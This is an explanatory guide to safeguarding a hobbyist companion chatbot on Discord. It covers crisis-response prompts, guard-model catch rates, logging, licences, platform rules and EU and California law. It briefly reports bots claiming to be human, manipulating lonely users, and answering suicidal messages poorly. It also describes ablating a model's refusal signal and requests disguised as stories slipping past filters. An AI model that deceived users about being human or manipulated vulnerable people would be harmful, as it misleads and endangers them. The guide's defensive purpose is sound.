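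When the researchers told the models to play popular characters from Character.AI, recommendations to seek help across all the symptoms fell by more than half for most models. Some of this drop is understandable, since a person talking to a demon-slayer might be acting out a story. But Mira is always in character, so her owner should expect her to do worse than the same model without a persona.

Even when the models gave a helpline, it appeared on average two-thirds of the way through the reply, and nearly all the helplines served the United States, England, Canada or Australia. A distressed teenager in Poland might have to read 300 words before reaching a helpline, and the number might not work there.

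Models may also withdraw when someone needs them to keep talking. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and Vaz (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to assess replies from the open model OLMo-2-32B. As signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the user to say more. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which Llama 4 Scout, another open-weight model, began one reply to a crisis message with "I'm glad you're looking for information on this topic!"

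The most promising remedy is a set of instructions that clinicians helped write. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 1,500 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. A second AI model checked each reply for 29 problems, such as ignoring what the person had said or giving false information. The table shows the share of replies with at least one problem for three models that could run on a home graphics card.

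| Model | No special instructions | Told that the post showed suicide risk | Clinicians' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% |

Telling a model about the danger without telling it what to do either didn't help or made things worse. Llama refused less often, but more of its replies had problems. The clinicians' instructions worked because they described how to reply. They asked the model to decide silently whether the person was in crisis, at elevated risk or neither.

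In a crisis, the model should express concern and acknowledge the person's distress. It should then give the emergency number and a crisis line, encourage the person to contact someone they trust, and end by asking whether they are safe now. The reply should stay under about 150 words and contain no general advice or coping exercises. It must never claim that the bot has contacted anyone.

Goel and colleagues print the full text, so Mira's owner could copy it into the system prompt in a few minutes. The owner would need to replace the American phone numbers with ones for the countries where members live.

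The large drop from 55.5% to 2.6% probably overstates the benefit for Mira. The models answered single posts and weren't playing a character, and the instructions asked for many of the things the second AI model checked for. Nobody measured whether the replies helped anyone. The owner should put these instructions above the persona, say that they override it, and test them with a dozen differently worded messages, including vague ones.

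In the same experiments, Goel and colleagues disabled the internal signal that makes Llama 3.1 refuse. The share of its replies with problems rose from 48% to 72% on a set of posts that included many it had originally refused. The model also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm at all. Someone who removes refusals so that a bot can play a better villain may also make it worse at talking to a suicidal user.

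The owner can add a fixed message that doesn't depend on the chatbot's judgement. If the guard model labels a member's message as self-harm, the front end posts a few sentences with the right crisis line numbers at the top. The owner writes these in advance and so knows exactly what the person will read, as with an AIML bot. Most of these alerts may be false alarms, so the message should be short and calm enough not to embarrass someone who was only complaining about homework. In a shared channel, the front end should try to send it privately.

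### Checking the reply before anyone reads it

The owner's last chance to stop a harmful reply from Mira is before it is posted. The front end holds each reply until the guard model has labelled it, and posts a stock line instead if the reply is labelled unsafe. The guard model that checks users' messages can also check replies, so this needs no extra memory.

The guard model should receive the member's message as well as the chatbot's reply, because a friendly question in the reply may be harmless on its own but not after a sexual confession from a thirteen-year-old.

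Guard models vary widely in how much harmful content they catch. *RealGuard* (2026) tested several of them. Llama Guard 3 and 4 each caught about 53% of harmful replies, while Roblox Guard caught 86%. Llama Guard 3 caught 63% of harmful requests, and Roblox Guard caught 84%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many of Mira's 100 harmful messages a day get through if the front end blocks everything flagged. With Llama Guard 3, 37 reach the model. If Mira refuses three-quarters of those, nine get a harmful reply, and the second check lets about four of those replies through. With Roblox Guard, 16 messages reach the model, four get a harmful reply, and roughly one harmful reply gets past the second check every two days.

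This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic. A request disguised as a story may get past the input check, the model and the output check for the same reason. Each check also adds false alarms. Still, the calculation shows why two mediocre checks and an ordinary model can work better than one very good check.

A purpose-built guard model is a safer choice than having Mira's own model judge its replies, although using Mira's model would save memory. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested how well 20 models could sort 2,123 real Replika conversations into eight kinds of harm or none. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family as Mira's, was right only 26% of the time. Many models also mistook harmless conversations for harmful ones. The test was harder than everyday chat because the researchers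 had selected many conversations on which smaller models disagreed.

Guard models are weakest at recognising the harms most typical of companion chatbots. Liao and colleagues found that existing guard models had trouble detecting manipulation, control and disregard for the user. They trained their own on failed companion conversations, and it reached an average F1 of 68% across the types of harm, 31 points higher than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with a matching policy. If Mira tells a lonely member that nobody else understands them, the output check will probably let it pass.

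A system designed for companions can do better. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports that a supervising model cut the share of conversations with worrying content from 12.9% to 5.2%. With the small open model Gemma 3 1B as the companion, the share fell from 14% to 3%, but the supervisor also interfered with about one in six appropriate conversations. These results are encouraging, but they come from only a few hundred conversations.

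### What to record and who reads it

Conversations with Mira take up only a few megabytes a day, so storing them costs nothing, but it does take some of the owner's time and reduce the members' privacy.

In half an hour a day, the owner can read 180 exchanges at ten seconds each. The owner should start with members' reports, then read the flags for self-harm and for sexual content, and then a random sample of the other flags. It is also worth reading some unflagged messages to learn what the filter misses. In the example above, about one unflagged message in 467 is harmful, so someone who reads 50 a day will find one about every nine days.

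Cercas Curry and colleagues recruited local students to label their data, partly because offensive material can affect people's mental health and it is easier to look after people nearby. Mira's owner should share the moderation with someone else, or stop for a while if it becomes distressing.

A log also puts members' privacy at risk. If the owner keeps only flagged exchanges, the log shrinks from 5,000 exchanges a day to 335, but those include most of the confessions, threats and sexual messages, so a leak would be almost as damaging.

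Shared channels largely avoid the problem because Discord already stores what people post there and everyone in the channel can read it, so the owner doesn't need a second copy. In private chats, the owner must either read confidential conversations or not know what Mira tells a teenager, which is another good reason to close them.

An owner who keeps a log should have it deleted automatically, perhaps after two weeks, unless a complaint is still open. The owner should store it on an encrypted disk and tell members about it before their first message. skuqre's rules give this notice by stating that the bot's handler can see what people send. The notice may also reduce abuse, if people restrain themselves when they know someone may be reading.

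A report command lets a member send a bad reply to the owner with one click or a short word. It should immediately hide the reply from the channel and attach the preceding messages, so the owner can understand the complaint without a complete log. No study in this area has measured how many bad replies people report. According to *Ethical bot-making*, just knowing that a human is paying attention can make people feel much less hurt.

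The off switch is a command that stops the front end. The owner should give it to at least one moderator who is awake while the owner sleeps, so that Mira can't keep running for days after something goes wrong, as MJ Rathbun did. An automatic switch is harder to set up well, because a bot that gets 335 flags on an ordinary day would need a high threshold, or a separate one for the most serious categories.

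### What one person should set up

Mira's owner does not need every safeguard at once. The table lists a minimum set for a shared channel of adults and a fuller set for a server that includes teenagers. The times are rough estimates for someone who can edit a configuration file and follow instructions.

| Safeguard | Minimum | Fuller set |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Closed runtime, chosen channels, no private chats | Also a role that moderators give out |
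| Rate limit | None | A daily limit, with a helpline in the notice |
| Input check | None | A small guard model, which refuses only the worst categories |
| System prompt | A few explicit rules and the clinicians' crisis instructions | The same, tested again after every change |
| Model | One with its original safety training | The same |
| Output check | A word list | The guard model as well as the word list |
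| Crisis message | Local helplines pinned in the channel | Also a fixed message when the guard model flags self-harm |
| Log | None beyond the channel itself | Flagged exchanges, deleted after two weeks |
| Reports | A named human contact | A report command that hides the reply |
| Off switch | The owner and one moderator | Also an automatic stop for the most serious categories |
| Time | An evening, then ten minutes a day | A weekend, then half an hour a day |
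| Extra hardware | None | 1 to 2 gigabytes of graphics memory |

The minimum set of safeguards leaves out the guard model because adults in a shared channel can see a bad reply, ignore it and report it. Teenagers are less likely to recognise bad advice or to complain about attention they enjoy. Mira's server has teenagers, so her owner should use the fuller set.

Before launch, the owner should also run the 100 requests from *SimpleSafetyTests* with the persona switched on. They are free, and reading the replies takes about 17 minutes. A bad result reveals a problem, but a perfect one is only mildly reassuring. Vidgen and colleagues stress that passing means only that the test found no problem, and a model that fails on 3% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100. The set also has no requests from lonely people who want company, so the owner has to add some.

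### When Mira should stay private or go offline

An owner who can't manage the safeguards their bot needs should keep it to themselves or share it only with a few adult friends who know how it works. The same applies to an owner who wants a flirtatious character but can't keep minors out, and to one whose members write in a language that the owner can't read and the guard model doesn't support. A model whose safety training has been altered should also stay private unless the owner can check its replies and restrict it to adults.

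If Mira ignores several of the owner's dozen test messages about suicide, or answers them with an in-character joke, the owner should change the prompt or the model before inviting anyone.

Once Mira is public, the owner should switch her off the same day for events such as a sexual conversation with someone who may be a child, encouragement of suicide or violence, or a leak of members' messages. The owner can bring her back after finding the cause and repeating the test that would have revealed it. If the same thing happens again and the owner can't explain why, Mira should stay offline.

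An owner who goes on holiday, loses interest or stops reading reports no longer has the fuller set of safeguards, even if all the software is still running. Mira should then go offline until someone is paying attention again. Because some members may have come to depend on talking to her, the owner should announce this a few days ahead and tell them where they can find a person to talk to.

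## How far licences and platform rules reach

Mira's owner can ignore most of this advice unless someone can require it. The model's developer can try to do so through its licence, and the services that carry Mira can do so through their own rules. Some of these terms overlap with the safeguards, such as keeping sexual content away from minors and giving users a way to complain. Their effect depends on whether the owner sees them and what happens if the owner ignores them.

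### What the licences forbid

Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow almost any use of a model. The main condition is that people who republish it keep the licence and copyright notices. Qwen3 and Mistral 7B are available under Apache 2.0, and Phi-4 under MIT. A hobbyist who turned one of these models into a flirtatious character for teenagers might break the law or a platform's rules, but wouldn't break the licence.

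Other licences come with an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers could use such terms to set legally enforceable limits on how others used their work. Many of these licences are called RAIL (Responsible AI License), or OpenRAIL if they otherwise allow free reuse. By the end of 2023, roughly 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024).

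Permissive licences are still more common than machine learning licences, which often restrict use. Jewitt, Li and colleagues sorted the licences of about 605,000 models on Hugging Face in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). They classed 63% as permissive and 19% as machine learning licences, and could not identify the licence of another 14%.

The table gives some terms that could affect a public chatbot.

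| Licence | Limits on use | What the owner must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | None | Notices, if the owner republishes the model |
| BLOOM's RAIL licence | No automated posts without saying that a machine wrote them | The same limits |
| Llama 3.1 licence | No presenting the output as human; users must hear about known dangers | A copy of the licence with the model, and the words "Built with Llama" |
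| Gemma 3 terms | No sexually explicit content, including sexual chatbots | The same limits, even if people only use the model over the internet |

The instruction in Mira's first persona to claim to be a real person would break Meta's terms if the model were Llama 3.1. The flirting would break Google's terms if it became sexually explicit and the model were Gemma 3. Neither would break Qwen3's licence. What the owner may do with Mira therefore depends on which model they downloaded, although the effect on a fourteen-year-old would be much the same. McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses, partly because the current variety confuses people, but would still allow special rules in fields such as medicine.

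An owner also can't learn how to prevent forbidden uses from a list of them. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) found that Meta, in its guide for people building on Llama 2, trusted them a great deal but gave few specifics. The paper pointed out that a chatbot with a narrow purpose is easier to protect, because it can refuse every question outside its subject. Mira is a companion that will talk about anything, so its owner can't use that defence.

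### How the terms get lost

Suppose someone fine-tunes Gemma 3 for roleplay and uploads the result with an Apache 2.0 label. Another person compresses that version and copies the label. Mira's owner downloads the compressed file, checks the licence and sees no limits on use.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that altered models that no longer have their parent's Gemma licence most often have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence instead. Neither of these mentions sexual chatbots. The new label doesn't cancel Google's terms, but the chatbot's owner has no easy way to discover them.

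Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from models into applications by searching GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. After discarding programs that mentioned a model without running it, they had about 136,000 projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Only 0.4% of projects kept the terms of a machine learning licence.

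The 35.5% rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When the researchers used the European Union's compatibility table, which leaves out the special terms of machine learning licences, the rate was 3.2%. In about 85% of the conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model with a machine learning licence. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%.

Most of the conflicts are closer to missing paperwork than to misuse. Machine learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence, and these projects left them out. Some may contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face to each user's computer, so it is debatable whether their developers distribute the model at all. The study shows that developers rarely include the limits on use with their software, but it does not show how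 often anyone exceeds those limits.

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers choose permissive licences out of convenience, because they know little about licensing, or because a platform makes that the easy choice. The researchers' software could recommend a compatible licence in 86% of the conflicts, so many developers could have complied without changing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* concludes that pressure towards openness seems to influence developers more than fear of legal action.

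*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) calls for ways to find out whether people follow limits on use. Checking this for a bot like Mira would be difficult without reading its conversations, which the developer has no access to.

### Whether a developer could enforce them

Henderson and Lemley (2025) reported in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that no model developer had yet tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order. Some developers had suspended users' accounts, but a person who runs a downloaded model has no account to suspend.

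If Meta sued Mira's owner in the United States because the chatbot, which runs on Llama 3.1, claimed to be human, Meta would first have to show that the owner had agreed to the licence. A contract binds only the people who made it, and the owner may have downloaded a compressed copy of the model from a stranger without accepting Meta's terms.

Open-source software licences get around this problem by relying on copyright. Nobody may copy the program without permission, and that permission comes with conditions. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify for copyright, because a court could see them as purely functional, like a procedure. In that case, a hobbyist running Meta's model never needed Meta's permission, and Meta would gain nothing by withdrawing it.

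Even if there was a contract, a court might find that federal copyright law overrides it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge in California ruled that the social network X could not use state law to stop a company from copying and selling public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses have a better chance in court than bans on competing with the developer, because bans on harmful uses protect the public and have less to do with copying. They still consider the outcome uncertain.

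Meta would also need a good reason to sue. AI companies train their models on text from websites whose terms may forbid it, so a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could hurt them in other cases. An unpaid hobbyist would probably also have little money to pay damages.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures than private companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. An owner can still treat an acceptable use policy as a warning about uses that worry the developer. An owner who has read and ignored that warning will find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

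### What Hugging Face removes

A model hub can enforce its rules without a court by deleting files or switching off programs that run on its own computers. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* describes a ban on all sexual material involving minors. Users must also take steps before uploading anything that others could use to make child abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face may remove the content and suspend or close the account, and the user can complain by email. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* adds bans on sexual content made without consent and on revealing other people's private information.

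Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository, but the site's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion. A public discussion suits a complaint about a wrong licence better than a teenager's complaint about a sexual conversation.

Enforcement has been weak, at least for sexual images. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, had deleted them. A separate archive site let people find the new copies by searching for the old name or link. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, although Hugging Face's content policy forbids such models.

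AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven made fake nudes without anyone bypassing a safeguard, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). MLex (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the requests in the site's biggest Spaces, the programs Hugging Face hosts for its users, were sexual.

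A harmful chatbot would be harder to spot than these image models. A model for undressing a particular actress may have her name in its title, but Mira's character is in a system prompt that doesn't have to be on Hugging Face at all. The content policy matters to owners who upload an altered model or run a bot as a Space, but it rarely affects those who only download a model.

The owner might also publish Mira's code on GitHub. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that encourage the use of AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual media of people who have not consented. GitHub considers how a project's authors have configured and marketed it. Code for an ordinary companion bot would easily comply with this policy, even if the companion flirted with adults.

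### What Discord requires of a small bot

Discord can enforce its rules against Mira's owner much more easily than Meta can enforce its own, because the owner has to accept Discord's rules to connect a bot and Discord can disconnect it at any time. Discord's *Developer Terms of Service* (2024) makes the developer of an app "solely responsible" for it, including its content.

The contract makes no exception for amateurs. The owner may be only 13 years old, but a parent may then have to accept the terms and is responsible for what the teenager does. Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024) adds more duties, and the table lists the main ones from both documents.

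| Discord's rule | What Mira's owner has to do |
|---|---|
| An app without an age-restricted label must be suitable for under-18s | Prevent sexual replies in ordinary channels |
| Users need a way to report problems | Provide a report command or contact, and act on reports |
| The app needs a public privacy policy | Write a page on what the bot stores and how members can have it deleted |
| Developers must encrypt stored data | Keep any log on an encrypted disk |
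| Developers may not train AI models on messages without Discord's permission | Not fine-tune Mira on its own conversations |
| Developers must delete data when the app closes | Erase the logs if Mira shuts down |
| Nobody may recreate an app that Discord has removed | Not bring Mira back under another name |

An owner who has the fuller set of safeguards in place already meets several of these requirements. The privacy policy is probably the easiest to overlook, because a bot works without one.

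The *Developer Policy* bars apps from obtaining health information or other sensitive data except in limited circumstances. This is awkward for any companion chatbot because users may volunteer such information. If a member tells Mira about depression without being asked, the rule doesn't cover what the owner should do. Not logging such messages would at least reduce the problem.

Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply to Mira as well as to its users. Sexually explicit content must stay in channels restricted to adults. The guidelines also ban text that sexualises children, even if the children are fictional or an AI wrote the text. The roleplays UpGuard found on two open servers would therefore break Discord's rules. Discord says it reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that works with the police.

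Neither the guidelines nor the *Developer Policy* specifically requires a bot to admit to being an AI. But users may not misrepresent their identity in a deceptive or harmful way, and nobody may run a bot through an account meant for a human. If Mira insisted it was a real person, that would be hard to defend under these rules.

In September 2026, Discord began sorting accounts into age groups, using signals such as the account's age and the kinds of servers the user has joined. It expects to ask fewer than 10% of users to confirm their age. Members in the teen group can't open age-restricted spaces, so a bot owner who wants a flirtatious character for adults can now put it in an age-restricted channel, and Discord will turn most teenagers away. Discord's estimates may sometimes be wrong, and restricting the channel doesn't help an owner who wants teenagers to use the bot.

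### When Discord acts

Mira could break these rules for months before Discord noticed. Discord reviews reports from users, moderators and outside partners, and finds some violations itself. Mira is too small for the review that larger apps go through. The previous rule would not have covered it either, since it applied to apps in 100 or more servers, according to Discord's *Change Log* (2026).

If Discord finds a violation, it can send a warning, demand changes, remove the app or close the owner's account. It considers the amount of harmful behaviour and whether the developer was negligent or encouraged it. An owner who answers reports and records what they changed should therefore be treated more leniently than one who never checked for problems.

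Discord also bans some accounts by mistake. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported that a software fault may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans. If Mira's owner were wrongly banned, members might lose the bot overnight without knowing why. A second person who can post an explanation would help, especially for anyone who had come to depend on it.

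Shapes was a service that let people create AI characters with long memories and add them to Discord servers. In May 2025 Discord banned it along with more than 100,000 bots that its users had made, according to GamingHQ's *Discord Bans 100,000+ AI Bots from Shapes.inc After Major Policy Violations* (2025). TechIssuesToday reported that individual bot-makers received emails saying that their application and Shapes had violated the developer rules. This was Discord's best-known removal of AI characters, and it had little to do with what any of them had said.

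The petition *Urge Discord to Reinstate Shapes Inc* says that Discord removed Shapes Inc without warning and gave "token logging" as a reason. A token is the password a program uses to log in as a bot, and Discord's *Developer Policy* forbids apps from collecting users' login details. The petition's supporters called the accusation vague and unproven. Discord later accused BotGhost, a service for building bots, of breaking the same rule. BotGhost had handled its users' tokens since 2018, according to a discussion on Hacker News.

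Discord removed these bots because of how a company had handled their passwords, regardless of whether their characters were kind and carefully written or cruel. Mira would have stayed online, because its owner runs the front end at home and shares the token with nobody. Discord could remove so many bots at once because they all depended on one company. If 100,000 hobbyists had each set up their own program, Discord would have had to find and judge each one separately.

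Shapes also continued after the ban. Appetizer Mobile's *Shapes App Introduces AI and Humans Into Group Chat* (2026) describes a separate app with more than 400,000 monthly users and $8 million in funding. People who followed a character there were no longer covered by Discord's moderators and reporting tools.

### Telegram and Twitch

Telegram would give Mira's owner less help than Discord. Anyone who finds a Telegram bot's username can normally start a private chat with it, where no server moderators would notice trouble. Telegram's terms of service forbid illegal pornography and the promotion of violence in publicly viewable bots, but an unkind or manipulative companion bot breaks neither rule. The owner would also have to build their own way to limit who can use the bot, which Discord provides through roles.

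On Twitch, the bot speaks live on its owner's channel, where viewers can easily report and replay a bad remark. Twitch suspended Neuro-sama's channel for two weeks for hateful conduct, so a streamer can temporarily lose a whole channel over what a character says. A hobbyist with 20 viewers is less likely to attract attention but faces the same penalty.

### Four places to put Mira

In the set-up described so far, the model runs at home and people reach it through Discord. The owner could instead run Mira as a Space on Hugging Face, which supplies the computer and the web page. The owner could also give Mira its own website and run everything on a rented server or the home computer.

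| | Hugging Face Space | Discord server | Website on a rented server | Website run from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private rules on content | The hub's content policy | Discord's developer and community rules | The hosting company's terms | The internet provider's terms, if they cover it |
| Who else can stop Mira | Hugging Face | Discord and the server's moderators | The hosting company | The internet provider, by cutting the connection |
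| What usually prompts action | A public report | A report by a member or moderator | A complaint to the company | A complaint to the right provider |
| Ready-made help with minors | Little | Age-restricted channels | None | None |
| What the owner keeps after a ban | Private copies | The whole bot, without its audience | Private copies | The whole bot, without its connection |

The model's licence is the same in all four cases and equally hard to enforce. Hugging Face and a hosting company can each shut Mira down completely, at least until the owner moves a copy elsewhere. A hosting company usually knows who pays for the server, but it has thousands of customers and little reason to check one chatbot's output until somebody complains.

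A Hugging Face Space may not suit Mira. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* lists tunnels and unauthorised bot interfaces among the things Hugging Face forbids. An owner who wanted to run the model in a Space and connect it to another chat service would have to check that the connection was allowed.

Discord could remove Mira from its platform, but the model and system prompt would still be on the owner's computer, and the owner could put the same character on Telegram the same day. The owner would have to delete any data obtained through Discord, though Discord would struggle to check this.

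Outsiders have the least control over a chatbot on a website run from home. The internet provider doesn't choose the persona and may not know the chatbot exists. A stranger who notices a problem can identify the network but usually not the customer, as SentinelLABS found with exposed Ollama machines. If the owner doesn't publish a contact address, an unhappy user may have nobody to write to.

The owners who most need private rules can escape them most easily. Someone who expects a ban can set up a website in a weekend and lose only the members who don't follow. A careful owner would lose more by leaving, because Discord provides moderators' tools, a report button and age-restricted channels for free. Mira's owner has good reason to stay there and, before opening any website, to build a report button and an age check for it. If a user is harmed on a home-run site and the owner ignores their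 messages, their only recourse is the law.

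## What the law asks of an unpaid individual

Legislators had companies in mind when they wrote most of the laws that could apply to a hobby chatbot, but few of them clearly exempt individuals. Suppose Mira's owner lives in Ireland, earns nothing from the bot, and has members in Ireland, Britain and California. Several laws could then apply at once. Whether each one applies often depends on a word or two, such as "commercial" or "platform", and no court appears to have decided what those words mean for someone like Mira's owner.

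### Provider or deployer

The EU AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that one person can be both.

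Individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from a deployer's duties, but not from a provider's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count an activity as professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. Someone who posts AI-made fake videos on social media in a personal capacity is exempt. Mira's owner probably is too, although regular payments from members might change that.

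The Act distinguishes a model from the system built on it, so the owner could have developed a system without training a model. Its definition of a "downstream provider" includes someone who builds a system around another party's model. Mira looks like a system the owner developed, since it consists of a downloaded model, a system prompt and a front end, and the owner chose the name users see.

The owner must also have placed Mira on the market or put it into service. Placing a system on the market requires a "commercial activity", which can be free of charge. The European Commission (2022) explains in the Blue Guide, its guide to EU product rules, that this means supplying something in a business-related context. Relevant factors include how regular the supply is, what the product is and what the supplier intends. In principle, occasional supplies by hobbyists do not count as business-related.

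This helps Mira's owner, though a bot that answers 5,000 messages a day is probably not occasional. The guide has also become less favorable to individuals. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's summary of the changes, notes that the Commission removed earlier guidance that sales between consumers are generally not commercial. An owner with no income, advertising or business plans still has a good argument that Mira is not on the market.

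"Putting into service" is harder for an unpaid owner to avoid, because its definition doesn't mention commercial activity. It means supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use, in the EU. Members who chat with Mira for fun are not deployers, so the definition covers the owner only if running Mira counts as "own use". The Commission's examples of own use are organisations that build systems for themselves. The Blue Guide adds that product rules on own use do not cover a private person who occasionally makes something for themselves outside any business. That exception fits Mira much better before launch than after it has gained 300 users.

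A lawyer for the owner could argue that the whole Act regulates a market, and that Mira has never been part of one. A lawyer on the other side could reply that the EU's new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, includes commercial activity in its definition of putting into service. Legislators evidently knew how to write that limit and left it out of the AI Act. Neither argument settles the matter. The owner would be wise to act as a provider at least for the duty to inform users, since that takes little effort.

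Releasing Mira's code as open source would not remove any transparency duties under Article 50, because the Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many rules but not from those. Article 50 places no duties on anyone who publishes only a component, such as a model or a front end, so the model's developer and the volunteer who wrote the front end do not have to tell Mira's members anything under it. Any such duty would fall on the person who put the parts together.

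Moving abroad would not necessarily help either. The Act still applies to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, though the Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough. An American owner who knew that a third of the server's members lived in Poland would struggle to argue that their use was unforeseeable.

### Telling people that Mira is an AI

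Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. The Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

The duty applies only to AI systems, and the European Commission excludes simple rule-based answers. A botmaster whose AIML bot only matches patterns to fixed replies therefore probably has nothing to disclose under this article.

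Providers need not tell people they are talking to an AI when that is already obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and the exception is unavailable if children or other vulnerable people may use the system. A character in a single-player game can qualify. The exception does not cover Mira, even as a lighthouse robot, because its server includes teenagers and because people on Discord also pretend to be robots.

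The notice must be clear and reach each person no later than their first interaction. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, nor is calling the bot an "assistant" or mentioning that it uses a language model. The "APP" tag that Discord puts beside a bot's name probably isn't enough either, since many apps contain no AI. If children may use the system, the wording must suit them.

Mira's first reply to each member could begin: "I'm Mira, a computer program. I use AI, and no person is writing this." The front end should add this notice itself instead of relying on the model to generate it, and would need to record which accounts have already received it. The owner could also change the bot's display name to "Mira (AI)" so that members see a reminder beside every message.

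One notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed for children and for companion bots that people may become attached to. The bot must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Mira's rewritten persona already says it is a program when asked. The first version claimed to be a real person, which would break Article 50 if its owner is a provider.

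That version might also raise a question under Article 5, which bans some AI practices. The European Commission's list of these practices includes deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age. Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a lie about being human would not be enough by itself. The bans would be more likely to apply to a bot that used the lie to keep a lonely child talking all night.

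For AI agents, the guidelines also call for disclosing the person the agent acts for. Scott Shambaugh could not find out who had started the agent MJ Rathbun, but he would have learned this from such a notice.

### Marking every reply

Providers have a second duty, which a hobbyist is much less likely to have heard of and would find much harder to meet. Article 50(2) requires them to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can recognise, and to make a means of detection available. The duty does not apply to source code or very short outputs, such as single words, but it does apply to Mira's ordinary replies.

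A visible label does not satisfy this duty. The usual technique for text is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that people do not notice but a program can detect. Mira's owner would need a runtime that adds the watermark and a tool that lets others check for it. Discord's software records that an app sent each message, but that record does not carry over when someone copies the text elsewhere.

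The Commission allows a provider to rely on a marking method built in by the model's developer or another supplier, though the provider remains responsible for whether it works. The provider need only use methods that are technically feasible, and cost can matter. But feasibility does not depend on the individual provider's resources, so a lack of time or skill would not by itself excuse an owner. An exception for live content seems unlikely to apply, because it requires that nobody store the output, and Discord keeps messages.

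Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If Mira's owner is a provider and Mira's output has no watermark, the owner is probably now in breach. This duty is a poor fit for an unpaid person, which is a good reason for developers and runtime authors to supply marking by default. One setting in Ollama could do more than thousands of hobbyists each trying to build a detector.

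### What California's SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, defines an operator as anyone who offers a "companion chatbot platform" to people in California. The law sets no minimum for users or income and makes no exception for volunteers.

The law excludes three kinds of bot. The first is a bot used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical help. The second is a video-game character that can discuss only the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is a stand-alone voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response. Mira fits none of these exclusions.

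| Duty under SB 243 | When it applies | What Mira's owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | Use the same notice as for the EU |
| Keep a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | Before the chatbot talks to anyone | Use the clinicians' crisis instructions and a fixed message with helplines |
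| Publish details of the protocol on the operator's website | Always | Put up a single page |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Always | Pin a warning and include it in the first message |
| Tell a minor that the chatbot is AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break | If the operator knows the user is a minor | Add a timer to the front end |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | If the operator knows the user is a minor | Keep the ban on flirting and check replies |
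| Report crisis referrals and protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from 1 July 2027 | Count the crisis messages Mira sends |

An owner with the fuller set of safeguards would already have done much of this. The report is the strangest thing to require of a hobbyist, though it needs only a count and a description of the protocols, with no personal information about users. It must also use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define that phrase.

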